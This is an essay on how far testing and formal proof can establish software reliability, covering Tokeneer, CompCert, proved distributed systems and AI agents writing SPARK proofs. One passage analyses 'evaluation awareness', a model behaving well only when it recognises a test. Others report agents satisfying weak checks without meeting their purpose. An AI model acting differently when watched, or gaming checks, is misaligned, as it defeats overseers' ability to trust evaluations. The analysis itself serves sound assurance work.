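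Majority voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131 across every trio of the 48 programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. So voting protects well against one unusually bad program, but poorly against a mistake that two of the three share. It doesn't protect against a wrong requirement, because every version starts from the same specification. The result also supports Krentsel and colleagues' doubt about adding more automated reviewers to catch what the others miss.

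Littlewood describes a different kind of back-up for a complex main system, which avoids some of the problem. The back-up is simple enough that engineers might prove it correct. Suppose tests show that the main system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, and engineers put the chance that the back-up contains any fault at 1 in 100. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in a million. Independence is easier to believe here than for two systems that might fail on the same hard inputs, because it only requires that the main system's failures be unrelated to whether the back-up contains a fault. However, testing can't establish the 1 in 100 figure, which is a judgement about a proof.

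### Prior beliefs and very rare faults

The 3/n bound doesn't give the probability that a particular program is good enough, because that depends partly on what one had reason to believe before the tests. A Bayesian calculation takes this into account. Littlewood published one with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993, and his later paper gives its result, which is that a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for the same time again.

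The result follows if the tester starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ clean hours, high rates have become much less plausible than low ones, and averaging over what remains gives

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. The system must have already run for 99 years without failure to have a 99 per cent chance of running for one more.

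A tester with strong prior evidence can do better, but most of her confidence then comes from that evidence. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a program fails once in a million hours and that it practically never fails. She runs it for 10,000 hours, more than a year, and sees no failure. Even the worse program had a 99 per cent chance of passing, so her belief in the better one rises only from 50 per cent to 50.25. Ladkin (2005) concludes more generally in *Taking Software Seriously* that anyone who wants to finish such a test confident of less than one failure in a million hours must start out that confident. He doubts that anyone could, because even very good teams deliver a defect in every few thousand lines of code.

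Whether those defects matter depends on how often they cause failures, which varies widely. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of faults that customers had reported in the company's software. In each of the nine products for which Littlewood reproduces his figures, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. At the other extreme, between 0.4 and 2.5 per cent of faults appeared on average at least once every five years.

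Adams's percentages count faults, not failures, so they don't support Ladkin's inference that statistical testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. For the first product in the table, the rarest third of the faults would cause less than 1 per cent of failures, while the most frequent 2 per cent would cause about two-thirds. Testing is therefore better than Ladkin suggests at removing most of the trouble users will have. It is still very unlikely to find a particular rare fault, which matters if that fault could cause a crash or a meltdown. A rare fault also appears more often as the number of users grows. One that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine will appear about twice a year across 10,000 machines.

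Debugging gives diminishing returns because some faults cause failures more often than others. The frequent ones appear first, so early repairs improve a program a lot, while later faults take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and 1,054 seconds after 74,364, a less than fourfold increase for nearly twelve times as much testing.

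Software may still reach very low failure rates, but nobody can demonstrate them by testing beforehand. Littlewood points out that the service records of recent civil aircraft had supported the claims made before they flew. But equally competent engineers had misjudged the Ariane 5 rocket.

### Where the numbers can work

Rob Ashmore of the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory thinks engineers give up too easily on measuring software reliability. His example in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) is a system that fails if a program and its mechanical back-up both fail, or if a third part fails. The back-up has a failure rate of 1 in 100 and the third part 1 in 100,000. Engineers who assume the program is practically perfect will focus on the third part. But if the evidence supports only a failure rate of 1 in 100 for the program,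 the program and its back-up fail together 1 time in 10,000, assuming independence, and deserve attention first. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would be enough to make that decision.

Some programs are also quick to test. Ashmore's team built an automated test environment for a control algorithm already in service, and it ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine would need under eight minutes to run the 4.61 million tests needed to establish, with 99 per cent confidence, a failure rate of at most 1 in a million. It could try every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings in less than four hours, so no statistical bound would be needed.

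Ashmore's examples suit small programs that respond to one input at a time. He concedes that for real-time software the same confidence would take 4.61 million hours of testing, which he calls "stretching the bounds of plausibility". He also assumes that the requirements are correct, that each answer can be checked automatically, and that the test inputs match those the software receives in use.

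Ladkin and Littlewood show how easily people overlook such conditions. They describe a client who wants to use a real-time operating system in a level 3 application and has records of 100 million failure-free hours, more than three times what the table requires. But an operating system keeps information in memory from one moment to the next, so an hour is not an independent trial. Only a complete run, from start-up to shut-down, could count as one, and the exact sequence of inputs in a run will almost never recur. The client therefore has far fewer trials than hours, and no practical way to show that future runs will resemble past ones.

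Other software, including some nuclear protection systems, does meet the conditions. These systems start each time from the same state, respond to a short series of readings and then reset. Engineers can therefore treat each response as a separate trial and use the on-demand half of the table in practice.

### When the assumptions fail

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the tests, not just a similar one. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the maintainer's records of normal operation don't include that combination. If it occurs occasionally in a new application, the software will fail occasionally, however long it ran without failure before. More generally, if a share d of real use consists of situations that the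 tests never include, the bound on the failure rate becomes about 3/n + d. A d of 1 per cent hardly matters for a target of 1 in 10, but it makes the test useless for a target of 1 in 10,000.

Conditions that nobody thought of as inputs can also affect how a program behaves. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who assured assessors that their program did not depend on satellite navigation signals and that they had deliberately avoided using them. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

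If the trials are not independent, the effective n is smaller than the number of trials. Suppose testers write 100 scenarios and run 30 slightly reworded versions of each, and the system always responds the same way to every version of a scenario. They have 3,000 trials without a failure but only 100 independent pieces of evidence, so the bound is 3 per cent, not 0.1 per cent.

The bound also assumes that the judge notices every failure. If the judge notices only a share q of failures, the bound rises to 3/(qn). Basili and Selby's functional testers noticed 70 per cent of the faults visible in their output, a rate that would raise the bound from 3/n to 4.3/n. This correction works only if the judge misses failures at random. A judge who never recognises a certain kind of failure, perhaps because the requirements don't mention it, provides no evidence about that kind, however large n is.

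A clean test record applies only to the version of the system that was tested. A repair, a new component or, for a language model, another round of training may raise or lower the failure rate, so under Littlewood's conservative rule the count of clean results restarts at zero. Developers who use an audit's findings to retrain a model therefore can't carry over its earlier clean results.

A system that can tell a test from real use undermines the bound in much the same way as the hidden maintenance mode does. AI researchers call a model's recognition that it is probably being tested "evaluation awareness". Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, but behaves in the rest as it would in use. Then only about 30 of 3,000 clean tests carry any information about real use, and the bound on its failure rate is 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If it recognises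 every test, the results place no limit on its failure rate in use. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because testers who see only good behaviour can't tell from the results how many tests the model recognised.

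## How software built to a formal specification has performed

Testing can't show in advance that a program will almost never fail, so developers who use the correct-by-construction approach concentrate on keeping faults out as they write the code. Programs built this way from a mathematical specification have had few defects, though much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the method.

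### Tokeneer, from requirements to tests

The best-documented example is Tokeneer, which controls entry to a secure room of computer workstations. A visitor puts a smartcard into a reader by the door and gives a fingerprint. If both pass, the system writes the visitor's permissions for that visit to the card and unlocks the door. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed Tokeneer for research and paid Praxis to rebuild the part that makes these decisions, in order to measure how much correct-by-construction development costs and how many defects it leaves. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) describes each step of the rebuild.

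Praxis started with the requirements. On the first day the team settled which parts it would build and which it would have to rely on, such as the door latch. It then drew up a separate, short list of properties that security depended on, including that an alarm must sound whenever the door is insecure.

The team then wrote a formal specification of about 100 pages in Z, a notation based on logic and set theory, with explanations in English. It covered what the system should do but not how, so the team could prove security properties of the specification before anyone wrote code. No proof could show that the specification was what the NSA wanted, so several people who knew the subject reviewed it with one person fluent in Z. Barnes and colleagues think a customer can learn to read Z in a few days, though learning to write it well takes longer.

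A second document in Z refined the specification into a design. Where the specification allowed several actions at once, the design specified which had priority. It also replaced abstract objects with data a computer can store. A certificate, for example, became a particular string of bits. The two documents had much the same structure, so a reviewer could compare them part by part.

The programmers then wrote the code in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada language in which every program has exactly one meaning. Programmers can give each procedure a contract that states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. For example, the contract for a procedure that sets part of a table to zero might require the start and end positions to lie inside the table, and state that every entry between them will be zero and every other entry unchanged. A tool turns the code and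 its contract into small logical claims and tries to prove them. If it proves them all, the procedure meets its contract for every input the contract allows. Tokeneer produced 2,623 such claims, according to *Safe and Secure Software Using SPARK* (2017) from Altran, the company that Praxis later became. The tools proved 2,513 automatically, engineers proved 43 with an interactive prover, and people judged the other 67 by reading them.

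Finally, the team tested the program against the refined design and made sure the tests ran every statement and took every branch.

Three people working part-time did the work in a year. They spent 260 person-days on it, including 96 on requirements, specification and design, 75 on writing and proving the core, and only 10 on system testing. The core has 9,939 lines of code, and another 3,697 lines of ordinary Ada connect it to simulated devices.

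A separate company, SPRE, then simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks. It logged two failures that counted against the project, both omissions from the user manual, and set aside some other failures as outside the project's scope. The results supported a reliability of 0.9999 with 90 per cent confidence. Barnes and colleagues, who include staff from Praxis, SPRE and the NSA, also report that nobody had found a defect in the core since delivery.

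### Praxis's five projects

*Recent results with Correctness by Construction and SPARK* (Chapman, 2005) lists Tokeneer with four earlier Praxis projects. The last row of the table is a rough industry average. It converts Capers Jones's figure of 0.75 delivered defects per function point into defects per line of code, assuming 50 to 130 lines per function point, which is typical of many common languages.

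| Project | Year | Purpose | Lines of code | Defects per thousand lines after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDIS | 1992 | Air-traffic information for London | 197,000 | 0.75 |
| SHOLIS | 1997 | Helicopter operations on naval ships | 27,000 | 0.22 |
| MULTOS CA | 1999 | Security certificates for smartcards | 100,000 | 0.04 |
| SAWCS | 2001 | Management of naval stores | 39,000 | 0.05 |
| Tokeneer | 2003 | Entry to a secure room | 10,000 | 0 |
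| American average | 2011 | All kinds | – | about 6 to 15 |

The gap is smaller than it looks because Jones's average includes requirements defects. Praxis judged its programs against the formal specification, so a program that follows a mistaken specification has no defect by its measure. Without requirements defects, Jones's figure drops to between 4 and 10 per thousand lines. Coding defects alone come to between 0.7 and 1.8 per thousand lines. The low end of that range is no better than the rate for CDIS, and the range is still far above the rates for the last three projects.

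CDIS had a formal specification, but it was the only one of the five projects whose developers did not use strong automated analysis of the code. Its defect rate amounts to about 148 defects, compared with about six for SHOLIS and four for MULTOS CA. This suggests that checking the code against the specification matters as much as having one, but CDIS was also the oldest and largest of the projects. Pfleeger and Hatton studied it independently in 1997. Tian (2014), in *Empirical Software Engineering*, uses their study to teach students how to evaluate formal methods. *Comments on Formal Methods Application* describes Pfleeger and Hatton's results as inconclusive and rigorous evaluation of formal methods as scarce.

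Praxis supplied all five defect rates and had an obvious interest in low ones. But three of the projects came with a warranty under which Praxis repaired defects for free, so those customers had good reason to report what they found. Praxis's customers tended to know what they wanted. The NSA, for example, already had a version of Tokeneer and could consult someone who read Z fluently. Barnes and colleagues themselves left open whether the process would work for very large systems or for anyone outside Praxis.

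Proof may not be the main reason for the low defect rates, either. Chapman acknowledges that projects using the Team Software Process, a method built on measuring and improving each programmer's work, also deliver 0.1 or fewer defects per thousand lines of code. That method doesn't require proof or a particular programming language.

Tokeneer's figure of zero defects is the least informative number in the table. If programs of its kind had 0.3 defects per thousand lines, a program of Tokeneer's size would have three on average, and about 1 in 20 such programs would have none. Tokeneer also had little chance to fail in use, because the NSA never meant to put it into operation, as Thomas acknowledged in *Bursting the formal methods bubble* (2017). Derek Jones, an engineer to whom Thomas was replying, suggested that few bugs had appeared because hardly anyone had used the software. Jones also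 pointed to later work that had found 20 new problems, half of which could make the system fail.

When the NSA released the code in 2008, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis read one of its largest files and found a logic error in under an hour. *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (Spinellis, 2008) describes the error. A variable records whether the system has had a fault while keeping its audit log, and once set it should stay set. But the programmer wrote "and" where the rest of the file has "or", so when the program deletes a log file successfully, it clears the variable and erases the record of any earlier fault. If the deletion fails and there was no earlier fault, the variable stays clear when it should be set. The proofs did not catch the error, presumably because no contract stated when the variable had to be set.

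Spinellis also disliked the coding style. The programmers had typed out the names of 17 log files one by one, when two lines of code could have generated them. He noted that such repetition makes mistakes more likely and inflates the project's productivity figure of 38 lines per person per day.

Other mistakes were found around the same time. The program reads a duration in seconds from a configuration file and multiplies it by ten before checking that it is small enough, so a very large number overflows and can stop the program while the door is open. According to Altran's slides, this mistake "escaped lots of testing". It also escaped proof, because the original team had left out overflow checks, which the tools of the time handled badly. Another line, probably copied from the one above, tests the wrong variable. Three coding mistakes in 10,000 lines is 0.3 per thousand, which is still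 low but no longer remarkable compared with SHOLIS.

Some of Tokeneer's weaknesses would remain even if its code had no defects. For example, the door stays unlocked for a set time after an authorised person goes in, so a colleague whose card the system has just refused can walk through. The security properties don't rule this out.

### Random tests on C compilers

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a study of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran the same kind of random tests on 11 compilers, including CompCert, whose developers had proved its core correct.

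The tool Csmith writes a random C program that has only one correct result. This is difficult because the C standard lists 191 situations in which a program has no defined meaning and another 52 in which the compiler may choose among several meanings. Several compilers then translate the program, and each translated version prints a number calculated from the final values of its variables. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote usually identifies which.

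The vote would fail if compilers tended to make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's student programmers did. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suspect this is because most bugs are in the stages that rearrange a program to make it faster, where different compilers represent the program quite differently.

Three years of testing compilers led to reports of more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, and the commercial ones did both within a few hours. The developers of GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which requires them to fix a bug before the next release.

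Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in the part that first processes the source, which nobody had proved correct. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, though the next tool in the chain happened to catch the oversized numbers. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the early stages. In early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code error, after about six processor-years of trying. Later testers did find bugs in CompCert.

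Yang and colleagues had no stake in CompCert and tried hard to break it, so this is better evidence than Praxis's own counts. The most telling result is that they found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler, where most of the optimization happens, but none in those stages of CompCert, which had proofs for them. The comparison wasn't randomized, though, so other differences may partly explain the result. CompCert handles only part of the C language, and its developers may have been unusually careful. Csmith also left out strings, floating-point numbers, recursion and several other features, so the results don't cover those.

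The unproved compilers also improved a great deal, partly because their developers fixed the bugs Csmith found. In a separate experiment with a million random programs, version 2.6 of LLVM, another leading compiler, mistranslated about 2,500, version 2.7 mistranslated 300, and version 2.8 mistranslated only 2. On this evidence, repeated auditing and repair can make a program nearly as reliable as a proved one, at least on the kind of input the auditors use. The proof also covers programs that Csmith would never generate, provided the definitions behind it are right.

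Osaiweran, Schuts and colleagues compared code that engineers at Philips Healthcare developed with a formal technique to code they developed in other ways. The formally developed code had far fewer defects, and the engineers produced it faster. But the two groups of code did different jobs, which may explain some of the difference.

### What proof costs

The usual example of a proof that took a lot of work is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that the rest depends on. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives its size in 2009 as 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day's work and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. All of Tokeneer, from requirements to acceptance, took about a fortieth of a day per line, partly because tools found most of its proofs automatically, while seL4's developers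 had to write theirs.

Kleppmann argues that for most software the bugs cost less than the proofs would, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. AI is now making proofs cheaper, but it helps less with deciding what to prove.

Industrial users keep costs down by proving less than full correctness. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* (Chapman, Dross and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels of assurance for SPARK programs. Bronze rules out basic faults, such as reading a variable before it has a value. Silver adds a proof that the program cannot fail through errors such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a table. Gold adds proofs of the few most important properties, such as that an alarm sounds when a sensor reading is out of range. Only platinum requires a complete specification of what every procedure does.

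Chapman, Dross and colleagues treat silver as the normal minimum because it adds a lot of reliability for little extra work. Britain's air traffic controllers have used a system called iFACTS since 2011 to predict aircraft paths and warn of conflicts. It has more than 200,000 lines of SPARK, and its developers stopped at silver, which involved more than 120,000 logical claims. Proof at that level does not show that the predicted paths are right.

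Full proof is much more work. For one library that keeps data in sorted order, the contracts were twice as long as the code, and extra code written only to guide the provers was five times as long. Such proofs are also fragile, since a small change to the program or the tool can leave a claim that no prover can verify any more. The developers of SHOLIS limited the work by aiming for the platinum level in the most critical part and silver in the rest.

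The French defence company Thales tried SPARK in 2016 and 2017 with engineers who knew Ada but not formal methods. One team had two days of training and 20 days of outside consulting, while another taught itself and had only online support. Both wrote formal specifications and proved critical properties of their software. This is some evidence that people outside Praxis can do this work, although AdaCore, which sells the tools, supported the trials. In 2019, the graphics-chip maker NVIDIA began using SPARK on selected pieces of its low-level software. It has since trained more staff and extended the use of SPARK to several teams.

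### Why proof is hard to add afterwards

In the Praxis High Integrity Systems presentation, Rod Chapman, one of SPARK's designers, uses the phrase "You can't polish dirt!" to sum up his argument against writing a program first and analysing it later.

His first argument is that a tool can only check a program if the program's meaning is fixed, and most programming languages leave some of it open. C, for example, does not specify which function runs first in the expression f() + g(). If both functions change the same variable, the result can depend on the compiler. An analysis tool could assume that f runs first, but that assumption will be wrong whenever the compiler does the opposite. It could instead try both orders, but every such expression doubles the number of cases, and 20 of them give more than a million. SPARK forbids these expressions, so its tools don't have to assume an order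 or try both.

Code written without proof in mind also lacks contracts. A tool then has to work out what a procedure does from its code each time another procedure uses it, and the resulting claims can become too complicated for automatic provers. If the analysis finds a serious weakness in the design, the developers may no longer have the time or money to change it. Chapman reports that the British military had tried to analyse finished critical software since the mid-1980s, usually at great expense and with dubious results. He cites the Chinook HC2 helicopter as a complete failure of this approach.

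Tokeneer offers some support for his argument. When engineers at AdaCore moved the code to a newer version of SPARK, the tools left 234 checks unproved. The engineers reduced this to 39, which they justified by hand, according to AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018). To do so, they had to reorganise parts of the program, for instance by gathering four variables into one record so that they could state a rule linking them. If code designed for proof needed this much rearranging, ordinary code would presumably need more. The engineers then planted four security flaws in the program, including a back door, and the tools found all four. AdaCore chose the flaws itself, so this was more of a demonstration than a test.

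Chapman's case is weaker if the aim is only to find bugs. He concedes that Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, which analyses finished device drivers, is very useful even though it can miss errors and raise false alarms. It has the advantage of checking a small dialect of C against a fixed set of rules for how drivers should behave. Csmith also found hundreds of bugs in compilers that weren't designed to be tested with it, and later tools found mistakes in Tokeneer that the original proofs had missed. None of these successes gives much idea of how many bugs are left, which buyers of critical software need to know.

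A trained language model is further from meeting Chapman's conditions than any C program. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that no programmer arranged for inspection, and its parts have no contracts. An auditor can still find faults in it, as Csmith did in compilers, but Csmith could at least generate test programs that each had a single correct output.

### What the successes have in common

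The fully proved programs do narrow jobs. Tokeneer decides whether to unlock a door, and CompCert has to produce machine code that behaves like the source. Their environments are also fairly stable. The C standard and processor instructions change slowly, and the Tokeneer team fixed its system's boundary on the first day. Most importantly, people can agree on what "correct" means. If a compiled program prints 0 where the C standard requires 1, everyone agrees that the output is wrong.

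Someone still has to write the specification. Yang and colleagues point out that automated proof can't reach many bugs in ordinary compilers because nobody has stated precisely what the code is supposed to do. The task is easier when a definition already exists. In 2010 Chapman wrote a SPARK version of Skein, a published algorithm that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Moy recounts in *SPARKSkein* that Chapman proved his version free of run-time errors and found a subtle bug in the original C version while doing this work.

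Developers of larger systems have succeeded by narrowing the property they prove instead of the job the software does. iFACTS does something complicated, but everyone can agree that it shouldn't divide by zero, and its developers proved that it never does.

If proofs were easier to produce, they could help with narrow properties of the software around a chat model, but they wouldn't help with the quality of the model's answers, which nobody can define mathematically. For example, a company that lets a model handle refunds could specify that its payment program must block any refund above a set amount unless a person approves it, and prove that the program does so whatever the model outputs.

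## Defects that survived proof

Suppose a company proves that its payment program blocks every refund above $500 unless a person approves it. A chat model using the program could still pay a customer $1,000 in two refunds of $500, because the specification limits each refund separately. If the program reads amounts in cents and the bank reads them in dollars, the program allows a request for 50,000 as $500 and the bank pays out $50,000. And if the compiler mistranslates the program, the proof may not hold for the version that runs.

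A proof's "trusted base" is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the specification, the model of the environment, and tools such as the proof checker and the compiler. Mistakes in the specification create the requirement gap, and mistakes in the model create the model gap. A proof can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, but the proof checker checks those, so people only have to examine the trusted base.

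### The unproved ends of a compiler

Csmith's random tests found errors in CompCert only in parts its developers had not proved correct. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines the whole route from C source to machine code for places where an error could still get through.

Monniaux and Boulmé worried least about the proof checker. CompCert's developers used Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs, and researchers have found about one critical bug a year in it. But Monniaux and Boulmé think such a bug is very unlikely to do harm, because it would have to let a developer prove something false by accident, without anyone noticing in the source code or in tests.

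The definition of C is a more practical concern. CompCert's proof relates its output to a formal definition of the language, which people wrote to match a standard written in English. In one rare case, CompCert misapplied a rule about variable names and reserved three bytes where the standard requires four. The lead designer of seL4, the proved microkernel, had a related reason for not relying on CompCert. His team's proofs use a different logic, and he could not be certain that both projects made the same assumptions about what C programs mean. If those assumptions differ, the proofs can't be combined, even if each is correct.

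Most of the known bugs were at the other end of the compiler, where unproved code expands the compiler's internal instructions and prints them as text for the next tool. In a version of CompCert for another processor, this code printed "and" for an instruction that meant "not and". The compiler rarely uses that instruction, and developers found the mistake only when they compiled randomly generated programs. In CompCert itself, a faulty check in the code for copying memory produced wrong programs on four kinds of processor without any warning.

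Some mistakes had not yet caused harm. For each instruction, CompCert lists the registers (a processor's small storage slots) that the instruction overwrites, and several of these lists were incomplete. The compiler happened never to store lasting data in the omitted registers. But a developer could have added an optimization that stored lasting data there, proved it correct, and released a compiler that produced wrong code.

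None of the problems Monniaux and Boulmé found were in the proved parts. They think systematically testing every case would deal with most of them, and they complain that academics focus more on exotic weaknesses in the proof tools than on these ordinary faults.

### Three proved distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each of these research systems keeps copies of data on several computers, and its developers had proved that the copies stay consistent in a defined sense. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while disturbing the network and the files. They found 16 bugs:

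| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and operating system | 11 | A Verdi server expected each client request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that the system carries out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | Under some conditions the tools could accept an incorrect program |

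Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, which can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite a newer value with an older one, and a lost message could leave a server permanently out of date.

Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none in more than eight months. Mature distributed systems without proofs have many such bugs, so the proofs did eliminate a difficult kind of bug. They also left auditors much less code to search, because the faulty components typically had only a few hundred lines.

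The researchers then built a set of tests for those components, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. But they designed the tests after finding the bugs, so the figure is weak evidence of how many new bugs they would catch. The study covered only three prototypes and concentrated on their source code and specifications, so it may under-represent bugs in other parts of the trusted base.

### Security software written by AI agents

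People wrote the code and proofs in the systems Fonseca and colleagues examined. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) gave both jobs to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents wrote encryption routines, secure network protocols and a messaging program in SPARK, the language Praxis used for Tokeneer. A human supervisor chose between approaches and reviewed results but wrote no code, contracts or proofs.

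The proof tool proved all 49,280 logical claims that the collection generated, including 5,039 for a data structure that a person wrote. For most modules, the proofs show only that the program has no run-time errors, which SPARK's developers call the silver level. The agents also proved that some older encryption routines with simple mathematics compute the right function.

Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than writing and proving comparable software by hand. The estimate rests on a single comparison. The agents needed about six hours of supervision for an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a similar program and proof. That is a factor of 40, which falls to about 20 after counting the time spent on review and on building up the agents' instructions. The gap would presumably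 have been smaller still with an experienced developer.

Two serious defects survived the proofs:

- **The FrodoKEM encoder.** FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and each packs a certain number of message bits into each coefficient. The agent's encoder always packed two, which is right for the smallest size and wrong for the larger ones. It passed every proof, and it passed the published test examples for the smallest size. The examples for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.
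- **The SSH keys.** In SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections, both ends compute their encryption keys by combining several fields in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of the fields. Every proof succeeded, and so did the opening exchange, which doesn't depend on those keys. The first encrypted packet then failed when the program was talking to OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

If the agent's SSH program had been tested only against a copy of itself, both ends would have computed the same wrong keys and the connection would have worked. To reveal the error, the test needed an SSH program written by people who had read the standard for themselves.

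Philipp describes the encoder defect as a case of a correct proof of a wrong specification. But he lists both FrodoKEM and the SSH program as proved only free of run-time errors, so apparently no formal specification defined the correct encoder or keys. A full and correct specification would have exposed both defects. But the agents also wrote the specifications, and an agent that misread the standard when writing the code could misread it the same way when writing the specification. Philipp therefore wants standards bodies to publish specifications that a proof tool can read.

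The agents also sometimes satisfied a weak check without meeting its purpose. The proofs did not cover some properties. For example, a program can compute the right answer and still reveal a secret key through how long it takes to run, so Philipp used separate tools to test for such leaks.

Philipp's later *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) used agents to build checkers for the tools that proofs rely on. It found errors in three proof checkers and five solvers, the programs that search for proofs automatically. One proof checker, drat-trim, read the number −010 as −8, because some programming languages treat a leading zero as a sign of base 8. It therefore accepted a "proof" that a set of conditions had no solution when it had one. A solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions, so it produced a valid proof about a different problem from the one it was given. Monniaux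 and Boulmé's confidence in Coq doesn't extend to tools like these, because Coq accepts a proof only if a central checking program confirms it, whereas many verifiers accept the answer of a large, fast-changing solver without checking it.

### Auditing specifications by trying to refute them

A proof can be no better than its specification, so auditors need a way to find errors in specifications. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces one as part of a test of how well AI agents write software and prove it correct. The test contains 43 small software projects with 2,705 formal specifications, which AI tools drafted or translated and people reviewed. An agent that suspects a mistake can submit a machine-checked proof that the reference program breaks a specification, that no program could satisfy it, or that several specifications contradict one another.

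One contradiction concerned Base64, a way of writing data as text that uses the equals sign as padding. One specification required the program to recognise this padding, while another required it to reject every character in a range that included the equals sign. Human reviewers had missed the contradiction, but an agent proved it in one line.

The audit found 38 defective specifications in nine of the projects. Eighteen contained a mistranslated definition, and 17 lacked a condition, such as a requirement that two lists have the same length. Repairs needed auditing too, since the second AI auditor rejected one of the researchers' first corrections as wrong.

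Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 defects and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 found by both. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many defects there were in all. Codex found 25 of Claude's 33, or 76 per cent. If it was equally good at finding the defects that Claude missed, its 30 finds are also 76 per cent of the total:

total ≈ 33 × 30 / 25 ≈ 40

By this estimate, the two auditors together missed only about two defects. Porter and colleagues had hoped to do the same calculation with Lucent's code reviewers, but the reviewers' lists usually had nothing in common.

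The estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the auditors' chances of finding a defect are independent. If some defects are hard for both, as some inputs were for Knight and Leveson's programs, then the defects Claude found are easier than average, and Codex's 76 per cent overstates the share of all defects it found. In an extreme case, there could be 80 defects, 40 of which neither auditor could find, and the formula would still give 40 from the same two lists. Defects also came in clusters, with 16 of the mistranslations in a single project, so the 38 finds represent fewer separate discoveries.

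None of Vero's auditors could report a specification for demanding too little, because the rules accepted only refutations and contradictions. Such a specification is true of the reference program and contradicts nothing. For example, "the output is in ascending order" is true of any sorting program, but also of a program that always returns an empty list. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't establish that specifications are complete, and they relied on human review for that.

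Vero also contains a milder real example. One project matches items, such as workers and jobs, at the lowest total cost, and its reference program uses an efficient but complicated method. Three of the four agents replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment, and proved that this met all 19 specifications. The program gives correct answers, but for 20 workers and 20 jobs it would have to try 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, which would take 77 years at a billion a second.

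### Cheaper proofs and thinner specifications

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would soon make proofs so easy to produce that formal verification would become mainstream. The remaining difficulty would be writing the specification and knowing whether the proved properties were the ones people cared about. He counted this as progress, because writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand.

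Proofs quickly became easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the project avoided writing specifications by using the fuzz harnesses that many libraries already have. A fuzz harness is a short program that feeds the library random data to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that each harness never crashes on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs.

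However, a harness usually calls the library in one fixed way, and the proof covers only those calls. As an example, Lim and colleagues made up a small library that returns stored data in chunks. It should limit each request to the data that remains, but it mistakenly uses the total size as the limit. Suppose it holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40, then another 40. The second request should return the last 24 bytes, but the library copies 40, including 16 from past the end of the data, which it shouldn't access. The proof succeeds despite the bug because the harness reads only once.

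Lim and colleagues measured how much the harnesses leave out by counting the library functions they call. Across 29 of the libraries, the harnesses called an average of 22.1 per cent of the functions. That figure may overstate their coverage, because calling a function once doesn't test it in every situation. The researchers also had AI agents write broader harnesses that can call functions in any order the documentation allows, and these reach 89.3 per cent. When they ran ordinary tests with the new harnesses, they found new bugs.

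They have not yet proved the libraries against these harnesses, and they expect this to be harder. A proof about one fixed sequence of calls can follow it step by step, but a proof about every legal sequence has to identify something that stays true however many calls came before, such as that the reading position never passes the end of the data. The earlier proofs therefore cost little partly because they established so little.

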